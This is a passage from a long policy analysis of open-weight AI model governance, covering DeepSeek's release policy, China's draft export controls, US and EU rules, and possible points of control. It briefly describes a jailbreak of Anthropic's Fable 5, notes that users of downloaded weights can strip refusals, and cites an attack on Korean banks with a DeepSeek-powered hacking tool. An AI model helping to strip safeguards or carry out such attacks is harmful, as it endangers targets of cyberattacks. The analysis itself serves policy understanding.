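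Some of these people would be judging the release of products they work on. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result. The committee that weighs the result is still part of the company, whereas Meta has promised a role for an independent board.

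Outsiders will be able to check part of the process. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card (a document describing the model) with every general-purpose model. The card will confirm that DeepSeek has carried out the assessment, name the risks covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for the release. But DeepSeek does not promise to publish the analysis behind the safety margin at L3, so readers would have to trust its analysis of the riskiest releases. ChinaTechNews adds that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may still need to test the weights themselves before using them in high-risk work.

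DeepSeek says that after a release it will follow public reports and research about the model and take complaints from users. It can use what it learns to improve the next model, but it cannot withdraw the weights. DeepSeek also says its licences and terms of use will cover the dangers named in the policy. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek has used for most of its weights, doesn't forbid any particular use, so the company would have to add terms to it.

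### DeepSeek's commitment to open weights and the first reactions

DeepSeek opens the document by saying it remains committed to publishing weights and does not consider openness a risk in itself. It argues that open weights speed up research, help the economy and make society less dependent on any single provider. It says they also let outsiders inspect how models behave, users keep their data on their own machines, and defenders adapt models to their needs. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) likewise presents the policy as a way to keep releasing weights while managing the risks.

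观察者网 reports that the document quickly led many developers in China to worry that DeepSeek would stop publishing weights, though the outlet thinks DeepSeek is setting a safety boundary and not simply retreating. The conditions on L1 models support the outlet's view, since they change little for a developer that is behind the closed frontier. The worry is more reasonable for a future DeepSeek model that catches up.

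Other early criticism concerns whether DeepSeek will follow the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with business. 程 asks how DeepSeek will measure the safety margin and whether it will keep testing models without their filters.

Business interests may sometimes push DeepSeek towards caution. Like Meta's best model, an L3 model would probably be worth a lot to customers, so DeepSeek could keep its weights private for commercial reasons and cite the policy as the reason.

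Other Chinese companies are moving in a similar direction. Alibaba and Tencent recently said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer, 观察者网 reports. If more developers do this, rivals' releases will lower DeepSeek's tiers less often.

DeepSeek's next major model, V5, could be the first serious test of the policy. If it is the strongest open-weight model in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will need the committee's approval before publishing the weights. If V5 comes out without the promised statement in its model card, DeepSeek has probably abandoned the policy or is not following it.

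## China's draft export controls on large models

DeepSeek's policy binds only DeepSeek, but the Chinese government could restrict every developer in the country. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks included unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In October the government published draft rules that would require Chinese developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of their largest or best models, but it promises to grant the licence automatically.

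### From the July talks to the October draft

The options in July went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that officials were also considering limits on funding for AI start-ups, and might make stealing or leaking a company's model technology a national security offence.

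OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* summarises a follow-up report that the commerce ministry had talked to the companies about a narrower option, limiting foreigners' downloads of weights while still letting them use the models as a service. That would have ended Chinese open release for the rest of the world without ending overseas sales. Milder options included light registration for basic tools. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised businesses that depended on a Chinese open model to keep a backup supplier.

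The ministries of commerce and science issued the draft, Announcement No. 48, on October 16. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (商务部, 2026). Companies would be barred from exporting the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones.

The public had until November 15 to comment, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version by early December. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, a requirement that took effect with the announcement. This applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign company take control of its owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

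The registration form covers who will receive the technology, where they are, what it is for and its expected price. These details suit a sale better than an open release, which is available to anyone, anywhere, usually for free.

### What the draft covers

The main AI entries, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, and the commerce ministry's spokesperson describe them, are as follows.

| Area | Prohibited | Restricted |
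|---|---|---|
| Large models | models trained on China's "core data" | models trained on "important data"; core technology of the largest or best models |
| Agents | high-performing agents for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work | agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Hacking | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI that helps find vulnerabilities |
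| Hardware | – | design of advanced AI and memory chips; technology for very large computing clusters |

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a researcher who says that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted. In the more detailed accounts, "core" and "important" describe how sensitive the government considers the training data, not how capable the model is. The draft would therefore prohibit exporting even a small model trained on core data, but would at most restrict exporting a huge one trained on ordinary web pages.

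The hacking entries are the closest the draft comes to a rule about dangerous capabilities in open-weight models. A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can find software flaws and write code that exploits them. If officials decided that such a model counted as malicious-code technology, its developer could not get any licence. Officials do not seem to read the entry that broadly now. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, although that model's predecessor had already completed a simulated attack on a company network.

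The agent entry could also cover models too small to be restricted for their size, if officials treated the underlying model as part of the agent. According to 荣, an agent can qualify by splitting a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the planning and 90% success on the steps, or by choosing correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time. 荣 expects the entry to affect the agent products of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

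### The three tests for large models

荣 lists three tests for the core technology of a large model, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion weights;
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world.

玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the same three figures. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions the size limit. However, Saillofest (2026) wrote in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA*, on the day of the announcement, that the draft left the threshold to be defined in the final version, and cited Bloomberg for the size and ranking tests. The later Chinese accounts agree with each other and are more detailed, so they are probably right about the draft, though the ministries could still change the figures.

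The compute test is the hardest to meet. The rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each token allows about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. By that rule, a model that uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

or about an eighth of the limit. With 100 billion weights per token, a model would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

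Kimi K3, which is slightly larger on this measure, would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 340 trillion, ten times the number implied by Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. Even GPT-5 would be under the limit, based on Epoch's more speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computation, and neither 荣 nor 玉渊谭天 explains whether it would count toward the limit.

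The size test covers far more models because it counts all of a model's weights, including those not used for a given token. A model that used all 2 trillion of its weights for every token would reach the compute limit after only 8.3 trillion tokens. But a mixture-of-experts model like K3, which uses less than 4% of its weights for each token, exceeds the size limit long before it approaches the compute limit.

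| Model | Weights | 10^26 operations? | 2 trillion weights? | World top ten? | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | no, about a fifth of it | yes | yes, in July | since July |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | probably not | yes | probably | since November |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | unknown | yes | unclear | yes |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | over 2 trillion | unknown | yes | unclear | no |
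| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | no, about a tenth of it | no | yes, according to 荣 | since April |

Moonshot plans to make Kimi K4 much larger than K3, so K4 would also exceed the size limit. If K4 used twice as many weights per token and trained on two and a half times as much text, its training compute would be five times K3's, or about 10^26 FLOP.

The result of the ranking test depends on how officials count models and when they check. AKE's *China* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third among all model families on several combined benchmarks in July. But if officials counted every version separately, three American companies with four strong models each could push every Chinese model out of the top ten. A model could also be in the top ten at launch but drop out before its weights are ready.

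A developer can avoid the size test by building a smaller model, and V4 Pro shows that 1.6 trillion weights are enough for a strong one. The ranking test is much harder to avoid, since few companies would make a model worse to avoid paperwork.

The three tests pick out models that are unusually large, expensive or good compared with the rest of the world, but none of them measures danger directly. The spokesperson also said the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). As with DeepSeek's tiers, a model restricted this year might be free to export next year even though it could do just as much harm. The large-model entry therefore seems meant mainly to protect China's technological position, while the hacking entries deal more directly with safety.

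### How the draft treats open release

The draft exempts technology already published as open source or in academic papers, and has a separate rule for technology that is about to become public. The weights of Kimi K3 and V4 Pro are exempt because they are already public, whatever their size or rank. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt, because Baidu has kept it closed.

A new model is not yet public, so publishing its weights counts as an export. If the model meets one of the tests, the developer needs a licence. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases and says developers will be able to publish almost as soon as they file. Each new version has its own weights, so the exemption for K3 would not cover K4.

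Early experience with registration fits this promise. 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by October 23, a week after the announcement, but it did not name the models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 19 days after the registration requirement began, is better evidence because the model is well over the size limit and was the best open-weight model in the world.

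The draft would not affect most overseas sales. A company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website without an export licence, because the weights would stay under its control. Installing the model on machines abroad would need a licence, which could be automatic if the company used its own cloud service.

Private deals with foreign cloud companies could be harder. If Moonshot gave Amazon the weights of an unpublished Kimi model, the weights would leave China for another company's computers, and the draft does not guarantee an automatic licence for that. But Moonshot could publish the same weights with an automatic licence. The draft may therefore encourage Chinese developers to publish their models instead of licensing them privately. It could also make it harder to give hosting companies a model early so that they are ready on release day.

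### What Beijing gains and risks from open weights

The Chinese government has good reasons to permit open releases. China cannot buy as much computing hardware as the United States, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China compensates by letting developers around the world improve its models. This makes American chip controls somewhat less effective. Open releases can also help Chinese chipmakers, because software written to run these models on Chinese chips makes customers less dependent on Nvidia.

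Open weights can also bring influence abroad. Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies built telephone networks in poorer countries. A country gets the model almost free, but needs computers, support and other services to use it, and often gets them from Chinese suppliers. Ethiopia took years to regain some bargaining power over its network, with help from a second Chinese supplier. The comparison is imperfect, since a country can replace a downloaded model far more easily than a telephone network.

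Chinese officials worry that others could use Chinese models against China. The spokesperson warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and of such tools reaching groups outside any state's control. Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much AI could help attackers, and by the summer China's downloadable models were approaching its level.

Beijing also wants to keep valuable technology from leaving the country. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. In 2025 its maker moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. The registration rule on foreign takeovers closely fits this case but has little to do with developers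 that publish their weights.

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing is unlikely to end open release over concerns that dissidents could use the models. People in China must prove their identity several times to get online and reach a large audience, so a model on a private computer would do little to help them organise. Officials already have other ways to control what people publish.

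Trivium China, a research firm, says Beijing is balancing competitive models, security and control. Open releases help Chinese models compete but can make security and control harder to maintain. The balance could change if a Chinese model took a clear lead, or if someone used one in a serious attack on China.

玉渊谭天 argues that openness helps safety. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so many more institutions can look for dangers once the weights are public. This is true, and CAISI's tests of Chinese models are an example. But tests done after the weights are published can't prevent their release.

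### A closing door or an open one

In an October analysis titled *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long support for open-weight models. In the spring, Chinese developers could publish a model of any size without an export licence, but the draft would require one for the models that keep open release near the frontier.

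Defenders of the draft point to the automatic licences and the exemption for public technology. The account 玉渊谭天 notes that the ministry gave more detail about what it would not control than about what it would control. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the account that officials had revised the technical limits over several months and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The lawyers still want clearer instructions on how to comply.

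For now, the evidence favours the defenders. In July officials were discussing whether to stop foreigners from downloading weights, and in October they proposed letting the downloads continue. Strong models kept coming out after the announcement. But both sides could prove correct, because the defenders' case concerns how officials plan to use the rules at first, while *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raises a concern about where Chinese policy is heading.

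The draft partly fits Dean's forecast that China would give up open source once its methods matched America's, because Chinese models are more likely to need a licence the closer they come to the top of the world rankings. But Dean expected secrecy, whereas Beijing has so far promised to approve the releases.

### How an automatic licence could become a ban

Once a release needs a licence, the government can stop it by refusing to issue one, without passing a new law or persuading each company. Officials could remove open release from the cases that qualify for automatic approval, or review some applications individually. The ministries have said they will adjust the catalogue as technology changes.

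Beijing can already put pressure on companies without the catalogue, as the Manus case shows, but the catalogue would make this easier and more routine. Developers would have to tell the government before a release, and publishing without a licence would be illegal. The rule would also apply to all Chinese developers, so a cautious company would not have to worry that a domestic rival would publish instead.

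Officials could apply the ban narrowly, withholding licences only from models in the world's top ten. Chinese companies could then keep publishing dozens of smaller models. China would still look like a strong supporter of open source, but its near-frontier releases could stop.

The draft controls could also slow releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and a three-month review would have put it about five months behind. It would have stopped counting as near-frontier only if officials had held it for about ten months. A short review would give defenders more time without ending near-frontier releases, although longer gaps between models would make each delay matter more.

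The final catalogue will give the first evidence of whether Beijing intends to restrict the strongest models. If it drops the promise of automatic licences for open release, or limits that promise to models below the three tests, officials will have decided to restrict them. A notice requiring companies to wait for an answer after registering would be a less visible move towards restriction.

If the wording stays the same, the timing of releases will be more informative. Chinese developers in 2026 have usually published weights within about two weeks of launching a model. A longer delay at one company could have many causes, including a chip shortage, a plan to sell access first or a safety problem. If Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all held back their largest models for months while publishing smaller ones on time, government pressure would be a much better explanation. The evidence for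 it would be stronger still if weights appeared on Chinese download sites but were unavailable abroad. Several new models just under 2 trillion weights would suggest that companies expected trouble getting licences, even if officials had not yet refused any.

GLM-5.4 is an early case to watch because Z.ai, which has promised to publish the model's weights, took part in the July talks. By December 5 the model had been available for only 12 days, so a delay in publishing the weights was still normal.

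## Legal limits in the United States and the European Union

Neither the United States nor the European Union forbids developers to publish the weights of a powerful model. The EU imposes safety duties on developers of the models trained with the most compute, and some of those duties are hard to carry out once anyone can download the model. American officials spent much of 2026 discussing limits on Chinese open-weight models but had not imposed any by mid-November.

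### American policy before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. It had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to keep collecting evidence on marginal risk and be ready to act.

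California came closer to setting a limit. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. An early version required developers to be able to shut a model down. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The developer would still have had some responsibility for versions that other people had modified for less than $10 million. If someone had spent a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals, the original developer might have had to answer for any resulting harm.

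Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but still allows them to publish their models' weights.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule did not cover models with published weights. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Commerce Department formally did so in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry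 and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds that nobody had enforced the rule.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured openness more strongly. It called for more American open models, partly because they could become worldwide standards, and let developers choose between open and closed release.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

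On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI, but never to a model.

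Commerce's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The jailbreak consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process written into law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

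Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or to give foreigners in the United States access to them.

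The order shows that the government can stop access to a model within hours and without a new law. The order's legal basis is less certain, because people who use a model over the internet receive only its answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce had also long told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not in itself an export. Businesses still have to take seriously the broader reading, under which remote access counts as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that they may need to control access through an API, and that letting a foreign employee use a restricted model could also count as an export.

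Sending someone model weights is much more clearly an export, because the recipient gets the model itself. A similar letter could therefore stop an American developer from giving unpublished weights to a foreign customer. A letter that arrived after the weights were published would achieve very little. Anthropic could comply in June only because it still controlled every copy.

The standard Commerce seems to have applied would also rule out almost any capable open-weight model. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, new releases across the industry would essentially stop. Users who download a model's weights don't need a jailbreak, because they can remove the refusals altogether.

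### Proposals against Chinese models

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July revived a debate within the Trump administration. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that officials might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods or technology. A source told Axios that listing the companies would in effect cut off American access to their models.

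The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. It might discourage them from paying a listed developer or working with it, but it does not in itself stop anyone from downloading weights the developer has already made public. Z.ai was already on the list when the department's own CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, and Amazon's cloud service later added GLM-5.3.

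The Commerce Department's power to prohibit transactions involving technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries fits the purpose better. It used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. That ban could stop Kaspersky's sales and the regular updates it sent to customers, but a published Chinese model can stay in use without its developer selling or updating anything.

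In 2025 the administration had also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A cloud company cannot honestly guarantee that a model with trillions of weights has no hidden faults, so most would probably have stopped offering Chinese models.

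In August 2026, the White House took a softer approach, drawing up a framework for working with developers before they release their most capable models. It does not plan to publish the framework, which Axios reports explicitly does not restrict open models after release. In October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that no company had yet been added to the Entity List over distillation, and that Washington was turning to limits on what the government buys.

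By November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage their use without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would be among the companies affected. It told Reuters that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American providers.

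Two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint report on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models to the cheap telephone equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Models are harder to trace than radio masts because companies can rename them, adapt them and build them into other products. The committees' twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and supporting an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

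The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner also cite attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to the public reports they rely on, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more direct evidence of harm than any laboratory test, though it doesn't show whether the attacker could have done the same with another model. None of the purchasing limits would have prevented the attacks, since they only affect American organisations that obey them.

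Other members of Congress want to compete with the Chinese models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Would people still be able to download Chinese weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American suppliers and partners of listed companies | yes |
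| Liability for hosts | American cloud companies | yes |
| Disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | yes |
| House recommendations | federal contractors, infrastructure operators | yes |

### How the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill in September 2026 (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)). It has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

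Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence would affect open models more than closed ones, although their summary does not mention open weights. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are published, while the developer of a closed model decides who may modify it. A developer that publishes weights would therefore have to consider what others could turn the model into, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

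During the pause, American developers could not build new advanced models to publish. The bill would also have the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This is feasible for a closed model in a few data centres but not for weights that thousands of people have copied. The bill could restrict Chinese developers only through the international agreements and export controls it calls for.

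### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

On July 24, 2026, while officials were discussing a ban on Chinese models, technology companies published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Hugging Face and Reflection. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

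The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Many of the signatories would benefit from this. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and start-ups save the cost of training their own. But OpenAI and Google, which also signed, mostly sell closed models, so the letter is harder to dismiss as the work of companies that profit from open ones. Only days earlier, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about the dangers of powerful open weights, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. It had also called for a national framework without explaining how the framework would treat open weights.

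The companies concede that open weights carry risks, because developers lose control of the weights on release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see. They also ask lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique and to address unlawful copying through narrower rules.

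Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on July 27 that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and considers the less dangerous ones a public good. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect his company from competition without making anyone safer, since attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate businesses. Anthropic wants measures on chips and distillation, as well as mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

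Amodei disagrees with the letter's signatories on whether open access favours defenders. In biology, he expects it to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He would settle the question by testing each model.

Such a test could still effectively ban some open models, because they would have to pass without the filters that protect a closed model. Anthropic's proposal would then have the same result as a ban on dangerous open-weight models, although it would not affect weaker models.

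Tech Policy Press, whose view is similar to Anthropic's, calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that the industry campaign went too far, because one can oppose a ban without exempting open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) finds the trade argument against open weights, which concerns subsidised Chinese exports, more plausible than the argument that open weights destroy the incentive to invest. If the concern is trade, a safety test is the wrong remedy, because a safe Chinese model would undercut American developers as much as an unsafe one.

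### Why published weights usually fall outside export control

American export regulations cover technology and software as well as physical goods. They generally stop applying to something once its owner has published it, meaning made it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. A scientist can therefore post a paper about advanced chips on a public website without an export licence, but might need one to send the same material to a foreign company before publishing it. Weights released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence easily fit this definition of published. Weights under a licence that restricts large cloud companies, like the one for Muse Spark Open, fit it less clearly.

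Commerce would have to create an exception for weights before it could stop a developer from publishing them. It has made such exceptions before. For years it required people who posted encryption software to tell the government where they had put it. In 2020 it extended the regulations to files for 3D-printing certain gun parts, including files posted openly online. An exception for weights could work the same way and cover, for example, models that reach a set level of ability in hacking or biology.

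Commerce could write such a rule without Congress, but it would probably face a court challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court later agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

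Model weights resemble source code in that researchers share and study them, but nobody writes them by hand or can read ideas directly from the billions of numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the film was not protected. An AI licensing office that held a model for a year without giving reasons would be in a weak position under these rules.

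A ban on Chinese weights would raise a slightly different issue, because Moonshot, as a foreign company abroad, has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive information from other countries. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted the delivery of communist propaganda by mail. The law behind the Commerce Department's power over foreign technology also protects "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat an attempt to ban it in 2020. But in January 2025 the Court upheld an act of Congress that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A new law focused on security would therefore stand a better chance in court than an executive order.

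### Where control could still work

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

| Point of control | What a government could require | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | tests or a licence | a developer in another country |
| Hosting sites | removal of the files | copies elsewhere |
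| Cloud providers | checks on customers, or liability | foreign providers or private machines |

Governments can control weights most completely before publication, when only the developer and perhaps a few partners have them. They can also find the developers fairly easily, as long as training a near-frontier model takes large data centres. But an American rule would bind only developers within reach of American law, and those developers have rarely had the best open-weight model.

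Hugging Face is based in New York, so the US government could order it to take a model down. That might stop casual users, but more determined ones could use Chinese download sites or file-sharing networks, or get a copy from someone who already had one. Kimi K3's size makes it slow to copy, but the whole model fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Tom's Hardware also expects an outright ban to be nearly impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded.

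Cloud providers may be better placed to control the use of the largest models. Uncompressed, Kimi K3 needs about 70 data-centre chips, and few people own that many. A criminal group could afford to rent them, at $2 to $3 per chip per hour or $140 to $210 per hour in total, but would normally have to rent from a cloud company. That company could verify its customers' identities and look for signs of an attack, much as OpenAI or Anthropic does. This control would weaken as smaller models caught up, since people can run those at home, and attackers could still use a provider in a country that required no checks.

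In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks the more basic question of whether anyone could implement a ban at all. Just Security has argued that export controls on open models would be porous and would damage American innovation and influence. Its later article, *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, questions the whole search for points of control, because AI developers around the world now build on one another's work. This argument is strong against controls meant to keep China from advancing but weaker against those meant to make attacks harder, which can reduce the number of attackers even if the most skilled ones get around them.

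### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter rules for those with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or number of users.

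This threshold is a tenth of those in SB 53 and China's draft. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 3 × 10^24 operations if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 a second.

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | SB 53 threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10^24 | below | below |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10^25 | on the line | below |
| Kimi K3 | 2 × 10^25 | above | below |

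The estimates are rough, and V4 Pro could fall on either side of the EU's threshold. But closed models use more computation each year, so developers who want to stay near the frontier will find it increasingly hard to remain below the threshold. The best open-weight models are therefore likely to face the stricter rules.

Below the threshold, the Act exempts open-source developers from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions make sense for ordinary models because people can examine the weights themselves. They do not apply to models with systemic risk, since inspecting a model does little to prevent someone else from using it in an attack.

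Many of the strongest open-weight models would not qualify for the relief anyway. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require a free licence, which excludes any that makes users above a certain size get separate permission. The licences for Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open all have similar terms. DeepSeek's MIT licence qualifies.

### Duties that are hard to meet after publication

Developers of models with systemic risk must test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Testing an open model is no harder than testing a closed one if the developer does it before release and tries to remove the safeguards as an attacker would.

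Reducing risks is harder because the developer of an open model cannot add filters to downloaded copies. It must either build protections into the weights or keep the weights private. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that users can easily remove such protections, so a regulator could reasonably ask whether the protections reduce the risk enough.

The developer will also learn of an incident only if someone tells it or the press reports it. It could meet its duty to report incidents by passing on what it hears, which may be very little. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless after release, so the security measures in the EU code of practice end when a developer publishes the weights. The Commission endorsed the code in 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they comply.

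The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model has open weights, the developer could delete the official download page and stop offering the model through its own service. European companies would probably stop using the model after such an order, but existing copies would keep working.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, so €15 million would be roughly a sixth of its revenue. For Meta, 3% would be about $6 billion. A developer with no staff or sales in Europe might not pay, but it would then have trouble doing business there.

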